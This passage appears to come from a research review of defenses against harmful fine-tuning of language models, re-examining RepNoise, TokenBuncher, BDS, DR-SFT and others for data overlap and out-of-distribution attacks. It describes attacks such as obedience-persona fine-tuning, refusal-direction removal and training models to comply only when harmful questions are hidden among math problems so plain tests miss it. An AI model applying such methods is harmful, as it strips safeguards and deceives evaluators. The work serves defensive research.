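| Original code, shuffled order, five runs | Worst runs close to the undefended model at the two higher learning rates | No reported result |
| Standard trainer | About the same as the undefended model | About the same as the undefended model |

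To isolate the effect of the overlap, someone would have to fill the top right cell by running the original code, in its original order, on the disjoint data. If the score stayed low, the overlap would have made little difference, but if it jumped, the overlap would be the likely cause. The bottom row can't isolate the effect, because the standard trainer had already removed the protection before anyone changed the data. So the overlap is a proven flaw in the experiment, but nobody has proved that it caused the good score.

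Switching to the standard trainer also changed more than one thing. The original code trained the model to predict the whole text of each example, including the question and the padding that brings short examples up to a common length. Qi and colleagues trained it only on the answers, which are the part an attacker cares about. They also added some randomness to the model's word choice when it answered the test questions. The original attack was therefore poorly designed, but it still raised the undefended model's score to 0.74, so the poor design alone doesn't explain why RepNoise resisted it.

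Simple arithmetic limits how much the familiar test questions could have hidden. If 75.3% of the questions were familiar, then

overall score = 0.753 × (score on familiar questions) + 0.247 × (score on new questions)

In the strongest of the original attacks, with 10,000 examples at the highest learning rate, the defended model scored 0.12 overall and the undefended model scored 0.73. Even if the defended model had scored zero on every familiar question, it would have averaged only about 0.49 on the new ones. Including the familiar questions could therefore have hidden a good deal of harm, but it probably didn't account for the whole gap unless the undefended model was also much less harmful on the new questions. This calculation doesn't account for the overlap between the defense data and the attack data, which could have lowered the defended model's score on every question.

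*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a later experiment. It introduces BECON, a defense that trains a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning achieves little, and compares it with RepNoise and TAR under LoRA attacks that used only harmful BeaverTails examples. The test questions came from BeaverTails-Evaluation. RepNoise's harmful score was 9.63 out of 100 at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 54.51 at 0.0001. TAR scored 56.08 at 0.00005. RepNoise's score also rose with longer training. At a lower learning rate, it was 15.74 after 20 passes over the attack data and 43.35 after 50.

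RepNoise evidently resists some attacks even when the test questions come from a separate list. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model, though TAR's high score shows that the attack worked. RepNoise's training data may also have shared questions with the attack data. Still, the results make it less likely that familiar test questions were the only reason for the original score. They fit better with a defense that slows weak attacks but fails against strong ones.

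### Who uses the disjoint splits

Nguyen and colleagues adopted the rebuilt data for Antibody in March 2026. They use 4,972 defense examples filtered from the RepNoise data, along with the 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions that Qi and colleagues had prepared. The November 2026 BECON paper describes the same three sets in nearly the same words for its fine-tuning-service experiments. Quoc Nguyen, Trung Le and Mehrtash Harandi co-wrote both papers, so these two adoptions come from one research group and are little evidence of what the rest of the field does.

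The two papers also report identical scores, to two decimal places, for the undefended model and for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster on the same tasks. The later paper evidently reuses the earlier results, so it doesn't provide a second measurement of those defenses on the disjoint data.

Even one set of measurements allows a rough comparison with Booster's original results. Nguyen and colleagues' objection about overlap also applies to Booster, but the 75.3% figure is for RepNoise's test set, and the overlap in Booster's could differ. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 test instructions, not 300, and took separate samples for the simulated attack and the real one.

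The closest match between the two setups is an attack on Llama-2 7B with 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful and the rest are film reviews:

| Test | Undefended model | Booster | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster's original data | 61.7 | 25.5 | 59% |
| Disjoint data in the Antibody experiments | 36.3 | 14.3 | 61% |

Booster removed about three fifths of the harmful score in both cases. If most of its advantage had come from overlap, the reduction would probably have been smaller on the disjoint data. The undefended model's score was 25 points lower on that data, possibly because the attacked model could no longer repeat memorized answers. But the test questions and the safety training data also changed, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

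Vaccine did less well, scoring 44.2 in the same film-review attack on the disjoint data, which is worse than having no defense. It had beaten the undefended model by 7 points in its original paper and by about 5 in Booster's rerun, with 10% harmful data in both. On school mathematics problems, its score on the disjoint data was nearly the same as the undefended model's, 23.6 against 23.9. This comparison is also uncontrolled, since Vaccine's performance may depend on the share of harmful data or on how each group implemented it. But it does show that a defense's rank can change between two tests that are both called BeaverTails.

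The new splits also make it less clear how much data Booster needs. Huang and colleagues found that 50 harmful examples were enough to bring its score down to 5.1. In the Antibody experiments, Booster scored 34.1 on the film-review attack with 1,000 examples, 22.5 with 2,500 and 14.3 with 4,972. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues varied the harmful examples, while Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the refusal examples by the same amount, which would weaken any safety training. The original experiment is worth repeating with disjoint questions before anyone relies on the figure of 50.

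Other recent work still draws its own BeaverTails samples for training. The experiments by Akram and colleagues and those on TokenBuncher both do this, but they take their test questions from elsewhere. To compare scores, readers therefore have to check which questions each paper used as well as which dataset it names.

### Disjoint questions can still be familiar

Qi and colleagues describe their rebuilt sets as "fully disjoint but in-distribution". They stayed with BeaverTails because Rosati and colleagues had claimed protection only against harmful data from the distribution that the defender had used, and an attack with a different dataset would not have tested that claim.

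The disjoint splits are therefore a fair test of RepNoise's stated claim, but a poor test of anything broader. The attack examples still come from the collection that supplied the defense data, and the test questions cover the same kinds of harm. For example, Rosati and colleagues print a BeaverTails question about how to pick pockets. A reworded version could pass the filter, and a model that had learned to refuse the original would probably refuse the reworded version too. Researchers could separate the splits further by grouping questions with similar meanings and assigning each group to a single split. They could also hold back whole harm categories. Rosati and colleagues did this in another experiment, but they point out that even this stays within the BeaverTails distribution.

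Separate splits don't ensure that the test prompts are new to the scorer either. Rosati and colleagues trained theirs on the 330,000 or so labeled entries in the larger BeaverTails release, so it had probably seen many of the test questions, along with human judgments of several answers to each. This familiarity may help it judge new answers to those questions, but its good agreement with human labels on BeaverTails may not carry over to other questions. The same scorer rates the defended and undefended models, so its familiarity with the questions is more likely to distort the size of the scores than to create a false advantage for the defense.

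### Overlap between datasets with different names

Test prompts can also overlap with training data from another dataset, which a careful split of one dataset can't prevent. HEx-PHI, for example, includes some instructions from AdvBench. A researcher who builds a defense with AdvBench and tests it on HEx-PHI may therefore be testing the model on questions it was trained to refuse. If the AdvBench instructions were in the attack data instead, the attacked model may already have learned answers to them. HEx-PHI's creators checked its questions against their own attack data in 2023, but that check doesn't cover the different training data that later researchers use.

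AdvBench is also much smaller than BeaverTails, with only 500 instructions, and a researcher who wants to save money may test on even fewer. In a test of 50 prompts, each one counts for two percentage points, so five rewordings of one request would determine a tenth of the score.

The overlap in the RepNoise data can't be used to estimate how common such repeats are in AdvBench, or how many AdvBench items a given HEx-PHI test contains, so each combination of datasets needs its own count. Checking the two lists for exact matches takes a few lines of code, and a paper could report the result in one sentence next to the number of test prompts.

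## Whether defenses hold when the attacker trains on unfamiliar harm

Even with disjoint splits, the attacker and the defender draw on the same collection of questions. To find out how much a defense relies on that, an experimenter has to build it with one kind of harm and attack it with another. Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise this way with three kinds of attack data: BeaverTails categories omitted from the defense, questions from HEx-PHI, and toxic text. RepNoise held up against the omitted categories but not against the HEx-PHI questions or the toxic text. Some newer defenses have done better on unfamiliar data, mostly by working during the customer's fine-tuning, when the provider can see the uploaded examples.

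### What RepNoise learns from its examples

RepNoise trains a model so that its activations (the numbers each layer computes from the text) move toward random noise on the defender's harmful examples. The main experiments used 10,000 harmful questions for this training.

The argument that this should slow an attacker comes from information theory. Let *X* be harmful input text, *Z* the activations it produces and *Y* the harmful text that the model writes in response. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much one of these reveals about another. Because the model computes *Y* from *Z* alone,

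I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

Turning *Z* into noise pushes the right-hand side toward zero, which forces the left-hand side toward zero too. These quantities are impractical to compute for a large model, so Rosati and colleagues base the noise term in the loss on a statistical distance, which they compute at every layer. They skip the words shared by the harmful and safe versions, mainly the question itself, because the model must still understand a question to refuse it.

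The theorem behind the method describes the starting weights from which training on a single dataset is least likely to succeed. The method should therefore protect against text whose activations resemble those of the defender's examples, but there is no clear reason to expect it to protect against other text.

One experiment suggests that RepNoise does not erase a general representation of harm from the model. Rosati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless BeaverTails pairs using only the model's activations. With the settings behind their main results, RepNoise lowered the classifier's accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points on average. Another version, which put far more weight on making harmful answers unlikely, lowered accuracy significantly but resisted attacks less well. The protection therefore does not seem to depend on removing the representation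 of harm, though this is weak evidence because such classifiers can rely on incidental features of the text.

### New categories from the same dataset

In the mildest test, Rosati and colleagues left five BeaverTails categories out of the defense data (crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit material) and then attacked with 1,000 examples from each. At the highest of three learning rates, the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on the category, and the defended model between 0.00 and 0.14. When the defense had covered every category, the defended model scored 0.11 after an attack of the same size and learning rate. Leaving out a category worsened the score by at most 0.03, a negligible amount.

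The score of 0.00 for sexually explicit material may not mean that the model refused. In other RepNoise runs with very low scores, the attack had left the model unable to write fluent text. A model that produces gibberish is useless to an attacker, so the defense has succeeded in a sense, but it hasn't preserved the model's refusals.

A new category is also a small change. The questions still come from the same conversations, and the same weakly trained model wrote the answers, so length, phrasing and style change little when the topic moves from theft to privacy. The categories also overlap, so a withheld category may not be entirely new to the defense. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether it withheld one category or all five from each defense. Withholding five of the 14 would be a harder test.

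These runs also came before the reruns in which RepNoise failed even on familiar data. The result is best read as a comparison within one setup. Where RepNoise worked, it worked about as well on a category it had not covered as on those it had.

### New questions from HEx-PHI

HEx-PHI supplies questions without answers, so Rosati and colleagues had to generate the answers. They generated the refusals with the ordinary Llama-2 chat model and the harmful answers with a copy of that model that they had already attacked with BeaverTails, and they checked both sets by hand. Although the questions were new, the harmful answers came from a model that had learned to comply from BeaverTails. If anything, this should have made the attack easier for a BeaverTails defense to resist.

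The defense still failed when the attacker trained on HEx-PHI. After 25 passes over 100 examples, the defended model scored 0.74, about as high as undefended models score after the strongest BeaverTails attacks. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples gave a score of 0.06. Rosati and colleagues then extended the defense with the 230 HEx-PHI questions the attacker had not used, and the score after the HEx-PHI attack dropped to 0.01.

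The 0.06 and the 0.74 don't establish that RepNoise blocks familiar data and lets unfamiliar data through, because the 0.06 may have little to do with the defense. Elsewhere in their paper, Rosati and colleagues attack the *undefended* model with 100 BeaverTails examples, using the settings from the 2023 fine-tuning study by Qi and others, and the score rises only from 0.04 to 0.06. If the BeaverTails attack in the HEx-PHI experiment was equally weak, the defense had little to block. Attacking an undefended model with each set of 100 examples would settle this, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

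The drop from 0.74 to 0.01 is better evidence, because only the defense changed and the attack stayed the same. However, the extra round of defense training used a different learning rate as well as different data. The rate was 0.0003, 15 times RepNoise's usual rate, and RepNoise is so sensitive to this setting that doubling it ruined the BeaverTails defense in another test. An extra round with 230 more BeaverTails examples at the same high rate would have shown whether the HEx-PHI questions caused the drop.

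It is also unclear which prompts produced these scores. Rosati and colleagues describe the 0.01 as a score "on the held-out 100 samples used for a HEX-PHI attack". They may have tested the model on the attack questions, which the defense had not covered but the attacked model had already trained on. In that case, the 0.74 shows that the model learned its training examples, which the defense was supposed to prevent, but not that it became harmful on other questions. If the test questions came from BeaverTails, as in the main experiments, the failure was more serious, because training on 100 unfamiliar examples would have undone the refusals that the defense was built to protect.

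The scorer was trained on BeaverTails, which has no malware category, so it could easily misjudge some HEx-PHI answers. But it would have to misjudge most of them to produce a gap between 0.74 and 0.01.

### A different task

Toxic text is further from BeaverTails, because the task itself changes. The model receives the start of a sentence and has to continue it, and the attacker trains it to continue offensively. Rosati and colleagues used 351 examples from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective, a moderation tool, rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1, so those scores don't depend on the BeaverTails scorer. The experiment ran in both directions, at three learning rates:

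| Attack data | Defense data | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | None | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| BeaverTails | None | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

A defense built with BeaverTails gave almost no protection against attacks using toxic text, and at the lowest learning rate it left the model more toxic than it would have been with no defense. The defense built with toxic text transferred better. It fully resisted the weakest BeaverTails attack, although its data contained no harmful questions, and it removed about two fifths of the harm at the middle learning rate. It lost most of its benefit at the highest rate.

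RepNoise can transfer some protection from one task to another, at least against weak attacks, but it is unclear why this happened in only one direction. The two defenses differed in their training settings as well as their data. The toxic-text version made four passes over its examples instead of one, and gave far more weight to making harmful answers unlikely. Those settings may have produced a defense that slows many kinds of learning. Building both defenses with the same settings would help show whether the settings or the data explain the difference.

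Attack data can also be unfamiliar because it contains no harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues repeated two such attacks from the 2023 study by Qi and others, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training on ten examples that teach the model to think of itself as an absolutely obedient agent raised the grade from 1.02 to 4.2 without RepNoise and from 1.03 to 3.4 with it. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of 52,002 instructions, raised the grade from 1.02 to 1.68 without RepNoise and from 1.16 to 2.13 with it.

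The paper concludes that RepNoise defends against both attacks, which overstates the results. RepNoise prevented only about a quarter of the increase under the obedience attack and made the outcome of the Alpaca attack slightly worse. These results fit how RepNoise works, because it makes harmful answers harder to learn and neither attack trains the model on any.

All the RepNoise results on unfamiliar data come from one 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Rosati and colleagues tested a larger Llama-2 and four Qwen models, but attacked them only with BeaverTails. They also report only one random seed per result, although the method's success can depend on the seed. Even with these limits, a single failure is enough to show that protection doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar data, but the good result on withheld categories needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

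### Shifted questions in reinforcement learning

RepNoise's problems with unfamiliar data could be peculiar to its method. TokenBuncher, which also has to be complete before the attack, instead lowers the model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next word, on harmful questions. Feng and colleagues prove that this limits what an attacker can achieve with reinforcement learning:

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ C · √H̄

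Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient that the attacker's training follows, H̄ is the average entropy of the model's answers, and C is a constant. If the entropy is close to zero, each training step hardly changes the model, whatever reward the attacker designs. But the bound depends on the entropy of answers to the *attacker's* questions, and the defender can directly lower it only for questions they already have. The defense works on new questions only if the low entropy carries over to them.

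The simpler version of TokenBuncher, which directly minimized entropy on the defender's questions, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score after the attack only from 45.0 to 40.5 here. The finished method does much better. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model on several of its own answers to each question. It also adds small random noise to the probabilities of unlikely words, so an attack that does shift the model tends to produce gibberish instead of useful help.

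Feng and colleagues tested the finished defense against unfamiliar attack data by varying the attacker's questions, with changes such as slang and role-play. The defended Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.75 or less on both HarmBench and StrongREJECT under three of the four conditions. Under the fourth, which they label "OOD", it scored 13.50 on HarmBench and 14.06 on StrongREJECT.

After the ordinary attack with BeaverTails questions, the same defended model had scored 0.75 on HarmBench and 0.32 on StrongREJECT, so the change of questions clearly weakened the defense. It left the model somewhat more harmful than an unattacked, undefended Qwen, which scored 7.75 and 5.75, but far less harmful than the undefended model after the ordinary attack, which scored 45.00 and 78.59. The second comparison is rough, because the unfamiliar questions might do less damage to an undefended model than the BeaverTails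 questions did. Feng and colleagues say the defense withstands moderate shifts in the attacker's questions, which seems fair if the claim is limited to moderate shifts.

Experiments by Feng and colleagues also show that a defense can fail even when the attacker uses familiar questions. They rebuilt several older defenses with BeaverTails and attacked them by reinforcement learning on BeaverTails questions. The topics were the same, but the model now trained on its own answers instead of the dataset's. On Qwen2.5-7B, RepNoise scored 48.50 on HarmBench and Booster 38.25, against 45.00 with no defense. Feng and colleagues used default settings for these defenses, which puts RepNoise at a particular disadvantage because Rosati and colleagues had to search for suitable settings for each new model. Still, a defense built against one way of learning harmful answers may offer little protection against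 another.

### Weighing the customer's data during training

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can avoid predicting the attack. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which gives each uploaded example a weight and keeps revising it during training. The provider needs harmful questions with safe answers, for which the paper uses BeaverTails, but no harmful answers. Training repeats two steps:

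1. The model trains on the provider's safe answers and the customer's examples together, with each customer example counting in proportion to its weight.
2. BDS compares the model's loss on each customer example with the weighted average loss across all of them, and changes the weight accordingly.

Leaving out some constants and random noise, the change in the weight of example *i* is

Δwᵢ ∝ sᵢ · (L̄ − ℓᵢ)

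where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the example, L̄ is the weighted average loss and sᵢ is the example's share of the total weight. An example with a below-average loss gains weight, and one with an above-average loss loses it. Because the provider's data keeps teaching the model to refuse, harmful answers stay improbable and their loss stays high. As they lose weight, the model learns less from them, and their loss remains high. The random noise is what makes the method Bayesian: it turns the updates into samples from a probability distribution over weights and models, given both datasets.

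The defense depends on comparing each example's loss with the average. When Hu and colleagues weighted each example by its own loss alone, the weights of harmless examples fell along with those of harmful ones, and the harmful score was 16.7 instead of 1.2.

For the test with unfamiliar data, they kept BeaverTails as the source of the safe answers and took the attack data from RealToxicityPrompts or AdvBench. The table also includes their results with BeaverTails attacks:

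| Attack data | Harmful share | Booster | BDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 10% | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| BeaverTails | 30% | 40.6 | 1.2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 10% | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 30% | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| AdvBench | 10% | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| AdvBench | 30% | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The source of the attack data made almost no difference to BDS. Its score was 1.1 with no harmful data, so none of these attacks had much effect. The model also learned the customer's ordinary task about as well as with Booster, or slightly better.

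Booster's scores suggest that whether a shared data source helps the attacker or the defender more may depend on how much of the fine-tuning data is harmful. At 10%, the BeaverTails attack did the least damage, so Booster evidently benefited from having trained with similar data. At 30%, the BeaverTails attack did the most damage, probably because a stronger attack overwhelms the defense and the resemblance between attack data and test prompts then helps the attacker. The three datasets differ in other ways too, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that in-distribution tests always make a defense look better.

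That explanation depends on the test prompts having come from BeaverTails throughout. Hu and colleagues report computing the harmful score from 1,000 instructions in the BeaverTails test set, and they name no other prompts for the attacks with unfamiliar data. In that case, the defense data and the test prompts both came from BeaverTails, and only the attack data came from elsewhere. A low score then shows that training on AdvBench did not destroy the model's refusals to BeaverTails questions. The model might still answer AdvBench requests, which an attacker who trained on AdvBench would presumably want answered.

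The choice of test prompts matters especially for BDS, because the model is trained on refusals to BeaverTails questions throughout the customer's fine-tuning. Two of the paper's other experiments, both with BeaverTails attacks at a 30% share, indicate how much this training contributes. The harmful score was 78.1 without the provider's safe answers, 11.2 with the safe answers but no weighting, and 1.2 with both. Most of the reduction came from mixing in refusals, and the weighting removed most of what remained.

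Training on BeaverTails refusals could therefore keep a BeaverTails score low even if BDS failed to give the AdvBench examples low weights. Hu and colleagues infer from the low scores that harmful data from different domains produces a similarly high loss and so receives low weights. That is plausible, but the weights would be more direct evidence, and their plots show how the weights change with the share of harmful data, not with its source.

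### Why seeing the data makes the problem easier

Comparing BDS with RepNoise or Booster is a little unfair, because BDS acts after the attacker has chosen the data. Let *d* be the defender's choice of method and settings, *D* the attacker's dataset and *H(d, D)* the resulting harmful score. A developer who publishes a model has to choose *d* first, and the attacker can then look for the *D* that works best against it. A provider chooses *d* after receiving *D*. For any function *H*,

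max over D [ min over d H(d, D) ] ≤ min over d [ max over D H(d, D) ]

The left side is the worst case for the provider, and the right side is the worst case for the developer. Seeing the data first can never hurt the defender, and it usually helps. (Both have to choose among methods that still let customers teach the model harmless tasks, or else the provider could simply refuse to train.)

BDS also works only if the provider controls the training, since someone who had downloaded the weights would train without it. The provider has to run the defense for every customer, but it adds little time. Hu and colleagues measured 2.04 minutes per pass over the data with BDS and 2.01 without it.

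RepNoise also has a harder task than BDS, because it has to make an entire class of behavior hard to learn, while BDS only has to detect examples that conflict with the model's refusals. BDS can do this even for a subject the provider never considered, as long as the model already tends to refuse such requests. If safety training never taught the model to refuse them, the harmful answers may have an ordinary loss and keep their weight. AdvBench is an easy case because its requests are blatant. RealToxicityPrompts is a somewhat better test, since a prompt to complete an offensive sentence looks less like a request for help with a crime.

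### Detecting harm with a deliberately broken model

Another defense for the fine-tuning stage has been tested on a more demanding combination of datasets. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), which compares two fixed models while a third learns from the customer's data. One fixed model is an ordinary safety-trained model, and the other is a copy that the defender has deliberately broken by fine-tuning it on 2,500 unsafe examples. If the broken copy assigns a word a much higher probability than the safe model does, that word is probably part of a harmful answer, and DR-SFT reduces how much the third model learns from it.

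With the paper's default settings, the formula for the strength of learning on each word simplifies to approximately

strength ≈ min( 1, 2 · p_safe / (p_safe + p_broken) )

where p_safe and p_broken are the probabilities that the two fixed models give the word. Words that both find equally likely count in full. A word that the broken model finds 19 times as likely as the safe one counts for only a tenth.

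An and colleagues took the unsafe examples for the broken model from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 19 harm categories, and used other datasets for the attacks to avoid contamination. In one experiment, they attacked with PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, and tested on HEx-PHI. In another, they took the attack data from BeaverTails and the test questions from its separate list of 700. A GPT-4 model judged the answers.

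After the attack, three undefended models gave harmful answers to 87.8% to 95.1% of the HEx-PHI questions, while models with DR-SFT did so for 1.8% to 3.9%. On BeaverTails, the undefended models scored 62.5 to 64.5 and the defended ones 8.8 to 17.0. In the BeaverTails experiment, the attack data and the test questions came from one source and the defense data from another. It therefore tests protection against unfamiliar harm more directly than the BDS experiment, where the provider's safe answers and the test questions both came from BeaverTails.

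The harm may not have been very unfamiliar. Many of the same researchers created PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and both datasets cover animal abuse, privacy violation, drugs and violence, among other subjects. Some of the questions may be similar or identical, and a count of shared prompts would be useful here too. It would also help to see results with a broken model trained on BeaverTails. If the score then fell well below 8.8, the change of dataset would have weakened the defense.

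DR-SFT does not seem to need much harmful data. Cutting the examples from 2,500 to 500 raised Llama-2's BeaverTails score only from 14.3 to 15.1, and with 250 it was 19.8. The defense can protect against unfamiliar examples, but it still depends on the breadth of the defender's data, which may matter more than the quantity. An and colleagues warn that the two fixed models may not differ enough on categories of harm missing from the broken model's training data.

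### Where protection has carried over

The evidence is strongest for defenses that a provider runs during fine-tuning. DR-SFT protected models against attack data from other datasets, including on test questions like the attacker's. BDS resisted attack data as different as toxic sentence completions, though apparently only on test questions from the defender's own source. Both methods weight each example based on how a model responds to it, so the defender doesn't have to anticipate the exact attack data. However, the model must already treat the harm in question as something to refuse.

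Defenses that a developer must finish before publishing a model have worked mainly when the attack data resembles the data used to build the defense. RepNoise resisted attacks using new categories of harm from the same dataset, and TokenBuncher resisted most of the somewhat different questions that its developers tried. When the attack data differed more, TokenBuncher weakened and RepNoise mostly failed, except against the weakest attacks.

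## How scores change when only the test prompts change

An experimenter can test an attacked model on a second set of prompts without retraining it. Any change in its harmful score must then come from the prompts, or from the scorer if that changes too. Several papers report scores on more than one prompt set. After an attack, these scores mostly rise together for undefended models but agree less well for defended ones, partly because of the scorer.

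### Why compliance spreads to other kinds of harm

Training a model to answer one kind of harmful question usually weakens its refusals to others. In the TokenBuncher experiments, Feng and colleagues attacked an undefended Qwen2.5-7B by training it on BeaverTails questions. They tested it on WMDP-evil, a set of specialist questions on dangerous subjects that they had reworded to make the malicious purpose explicit. Its accuracy rose from 15.0% to 65.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it scored 57.2% before the attack and 57.1% after. The attack apparently taught the model few new facts and mainly made it refuse fewer of the questions it could already answer.

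An attack can have this effect even without harmful training data. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2023 obedience attack with 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, starting each answer with a promise to obey. After fine-tuning on these examples, Llama-2 failed to refuse 89.45% of 275 HEx-PHI questions, up from 3.27%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 94.91%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the clean examples raised the rate from 5.45% to 48.72%, and the harmful ones to 75.64%. These figures count every answer without a stock refusal phrase, so they include some vague or useless answers. Even so, a model that stops refusing after training on harmless instructions can't have learned harmful behavior topic by topic.

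Feng and colleagues cite 2025 research by Jan Betley and others, who fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of harm, insecure code, and found that the models became harmful more broadly. This is only indirect evidence about refusals. A direct test would fine-tune a model on harmful examples from one BeaverTails category and report its score on each of the other 13.

This is probably because refusals on different subjects depend on shared features of the model, such as how an answer begins. A refusal to explain burglary and a refusal to write malware tend to open with the same few words. An and colleagues compared a safe model with their deliberately broken copy, word by word, and found the strongest signs of harm near the start of harmful answers. Training that makes a model less likely to begin one refusal will therefore tend to make it less likely to begin others. In the gradient approximation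 behind Antibody, two harmful examples on unrelated subjects can pull the weights in similar directions because their answers open in similar ways.

Some attacks target the shared features directly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for testing how well open models withstand tampering, describes attacks that remove "refusal directions", patterns in a model's activations associated with refusing. Such attacks could hardly work across subjects if each subject had its own safeguard.

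An attacker can also deliberately keep compliance from spreading to plain harmful questions. An and colleagues trained models to answer harmful questions placed among school mathematics problems and to refuse harmful questions that stood alone. After this training, an undefended Gemma-3-4B answered fewer than 0.1% of harmful questions on their own and 91.2% of those that came with mathematics problems. For Llama-2, the figures were 1.8% and 85.5%. An experimenter who asked only plain questions would have judged both models safe, so testers can't rely on compliance spreading to those questions when an attacker wants to hide the damage.

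### Why a defended model needs a second test

Because compliance spreads from one subject to others, it is reasonable to test an *undefended* model on questions from the attacker's dataset. The attack has probably weakened refusals on those questions, and the model has had no extra training to refuse them. If the score rises sharply, the experimenter can be fairly confident that refusals on other subjects have weakened too.

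For a defended model, a low score on the same questions is ambiguous, as it was for BDS. The defense may have stopped the attack, or it may only have made the model more likely to refuse questions like those in the defense data. Suppose an attack raises an undefended model's score to 60% on both BeaverTails and another prompt set, and the defended model scores 5% on BeaverTails. Its score on the other set could be 5% or 60%, and the BeaverTails result doesn't show which is more likely.

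Wang and colleagues changed the source of the defense data while keeping the attack and the test questions fixed. Their defense is for fine-tuning services. The provider adds a few harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, to the customer's data and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each question. The model learns to associate the string with refusing, and the provider then adds the string to every conversation with the fine-tuned model.

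The questions for both the defense and the test came from HEx-PHI. Wang and colleagues randomly took five questions from each of its 11 categories, 55 in all, as a pool for the defense and kept the other 275 for testing. The default defense uses only 11 of the 55, one per category. They compared it with versions that used 11 random questions from the same pool or 11 questions written by a Llama-2 model whose safety training they had broken:

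| Source of the defense's 11 questions | Test questions not refused |
|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, one from each category | 3.64% |
| HEx-PHI, chosen at random | 7.64% |
| Written by the broken Llama-2 | 20.73% |
| No defense | 94.91% |

The defense allowed more than five times as many answers when its examples came from outside the benchmark. Those examples still covered the same subjects and differed mainly in their source, because the broken model that wrote them had first seen a sample question from each category. Each row used only one set of 11 questions, so luck could explain the gap of just 11 answers between the first two rows. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between 10 unrefused questions and 57. But the defense still prevented most of the harm with the generated questions, so the shared source improved its score but was not the main reason it worked.

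The experiment also shows that a prompt set such as HEx-PHI is in-distribution or out-of-distribution only relative to the other data in an experiment. Researchers who build a defense with BeaverTails often use HEx-PHI as an outside test, but Wang and colleagues took their defense data from it, and the RepNoise experiments used it for both attack and defense data.

A benchmark's name can also mislead readers about the attack data. An and colleagues refer to fine-tuning on HEx-PHI, but when they describe their setup, they identify the training set as PureBad.

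### The same models on several prompt sets

Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning as an attack with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ready-made harmful answers. Both attacks used the same BeaverTails questions. The table shows their results for the undefended Qwen2.5-7B. The BeaverTails classifier scored the model's answers to HarmBench and StrongREJECT prompts, and the WMDP-evil column gives accuracy.

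| State of the model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 7.75 | 5.75 | 14.96 |
| Supervised, learning rate 0.000001 | 22.75 | 30.03 | 30.35 |
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00001 | 38.25 | 65.50 | 52.08 |
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00005 | 44.00 | 68.05 | 11.80 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.00 | 78.59 | 65.34 |

The three scores rise together through the first three rows, as one would expect if compliance spreads, but not after that. The last two models are almost equally harmful on HarmBench, but one answers about 12% of the WMDP-evil questions correctly and the other about 65%. The strong supervised attack probably damaged the abilities of the lower-scoring model, since its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 89.4% to 49.4%. That model complied but had become much less capable, which a test of compliance alone would not detect.

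TokenBuncher's results are much more consistent. Feng and colleagues applied the defense to three models and attacked each with four reinforcement-learning methods, using BeaverTails questions for both the defense and the attack. All 24 resulting scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT were 2% or lower. The undefended models scored between 43% and 86%, so a successful attack would have shown up in these scores. This is good evidence that protection built with BeaverTails can extend to other test prompts when the defense stops the attack almost completely.

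The older defenses in the same comparison mostly reduced the damage without preventing it, and their ranking depended on the test. Two of them, CTRAP and SEAM, are designed to make a model's general abilities collapse if anyone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The next table covers one of the four attacks on Ministral-8B. The last two columns show how the second scorer, the language model Llama-3.1-70B, rated the same answers. Higher numbers are worse in every column.

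| Defense | HarmBench, classifier (%) | StrongREJECT, classifier (%) | HarmBench, language model | StrongREJECT, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.50 | 83.71 | 8.84 | 8.66 |
| RepNoise | 50.50 | 79.87 | 9.03 | 9.61 |
| CTRAP | 40.75 | 85.62 | 8.44 | 9.15 |
| Booster | 46.00 | 71.24 | 5.21 | 6.22 |
| SEAM | 43.25 | 75.72 | 5.61 | 7.52 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

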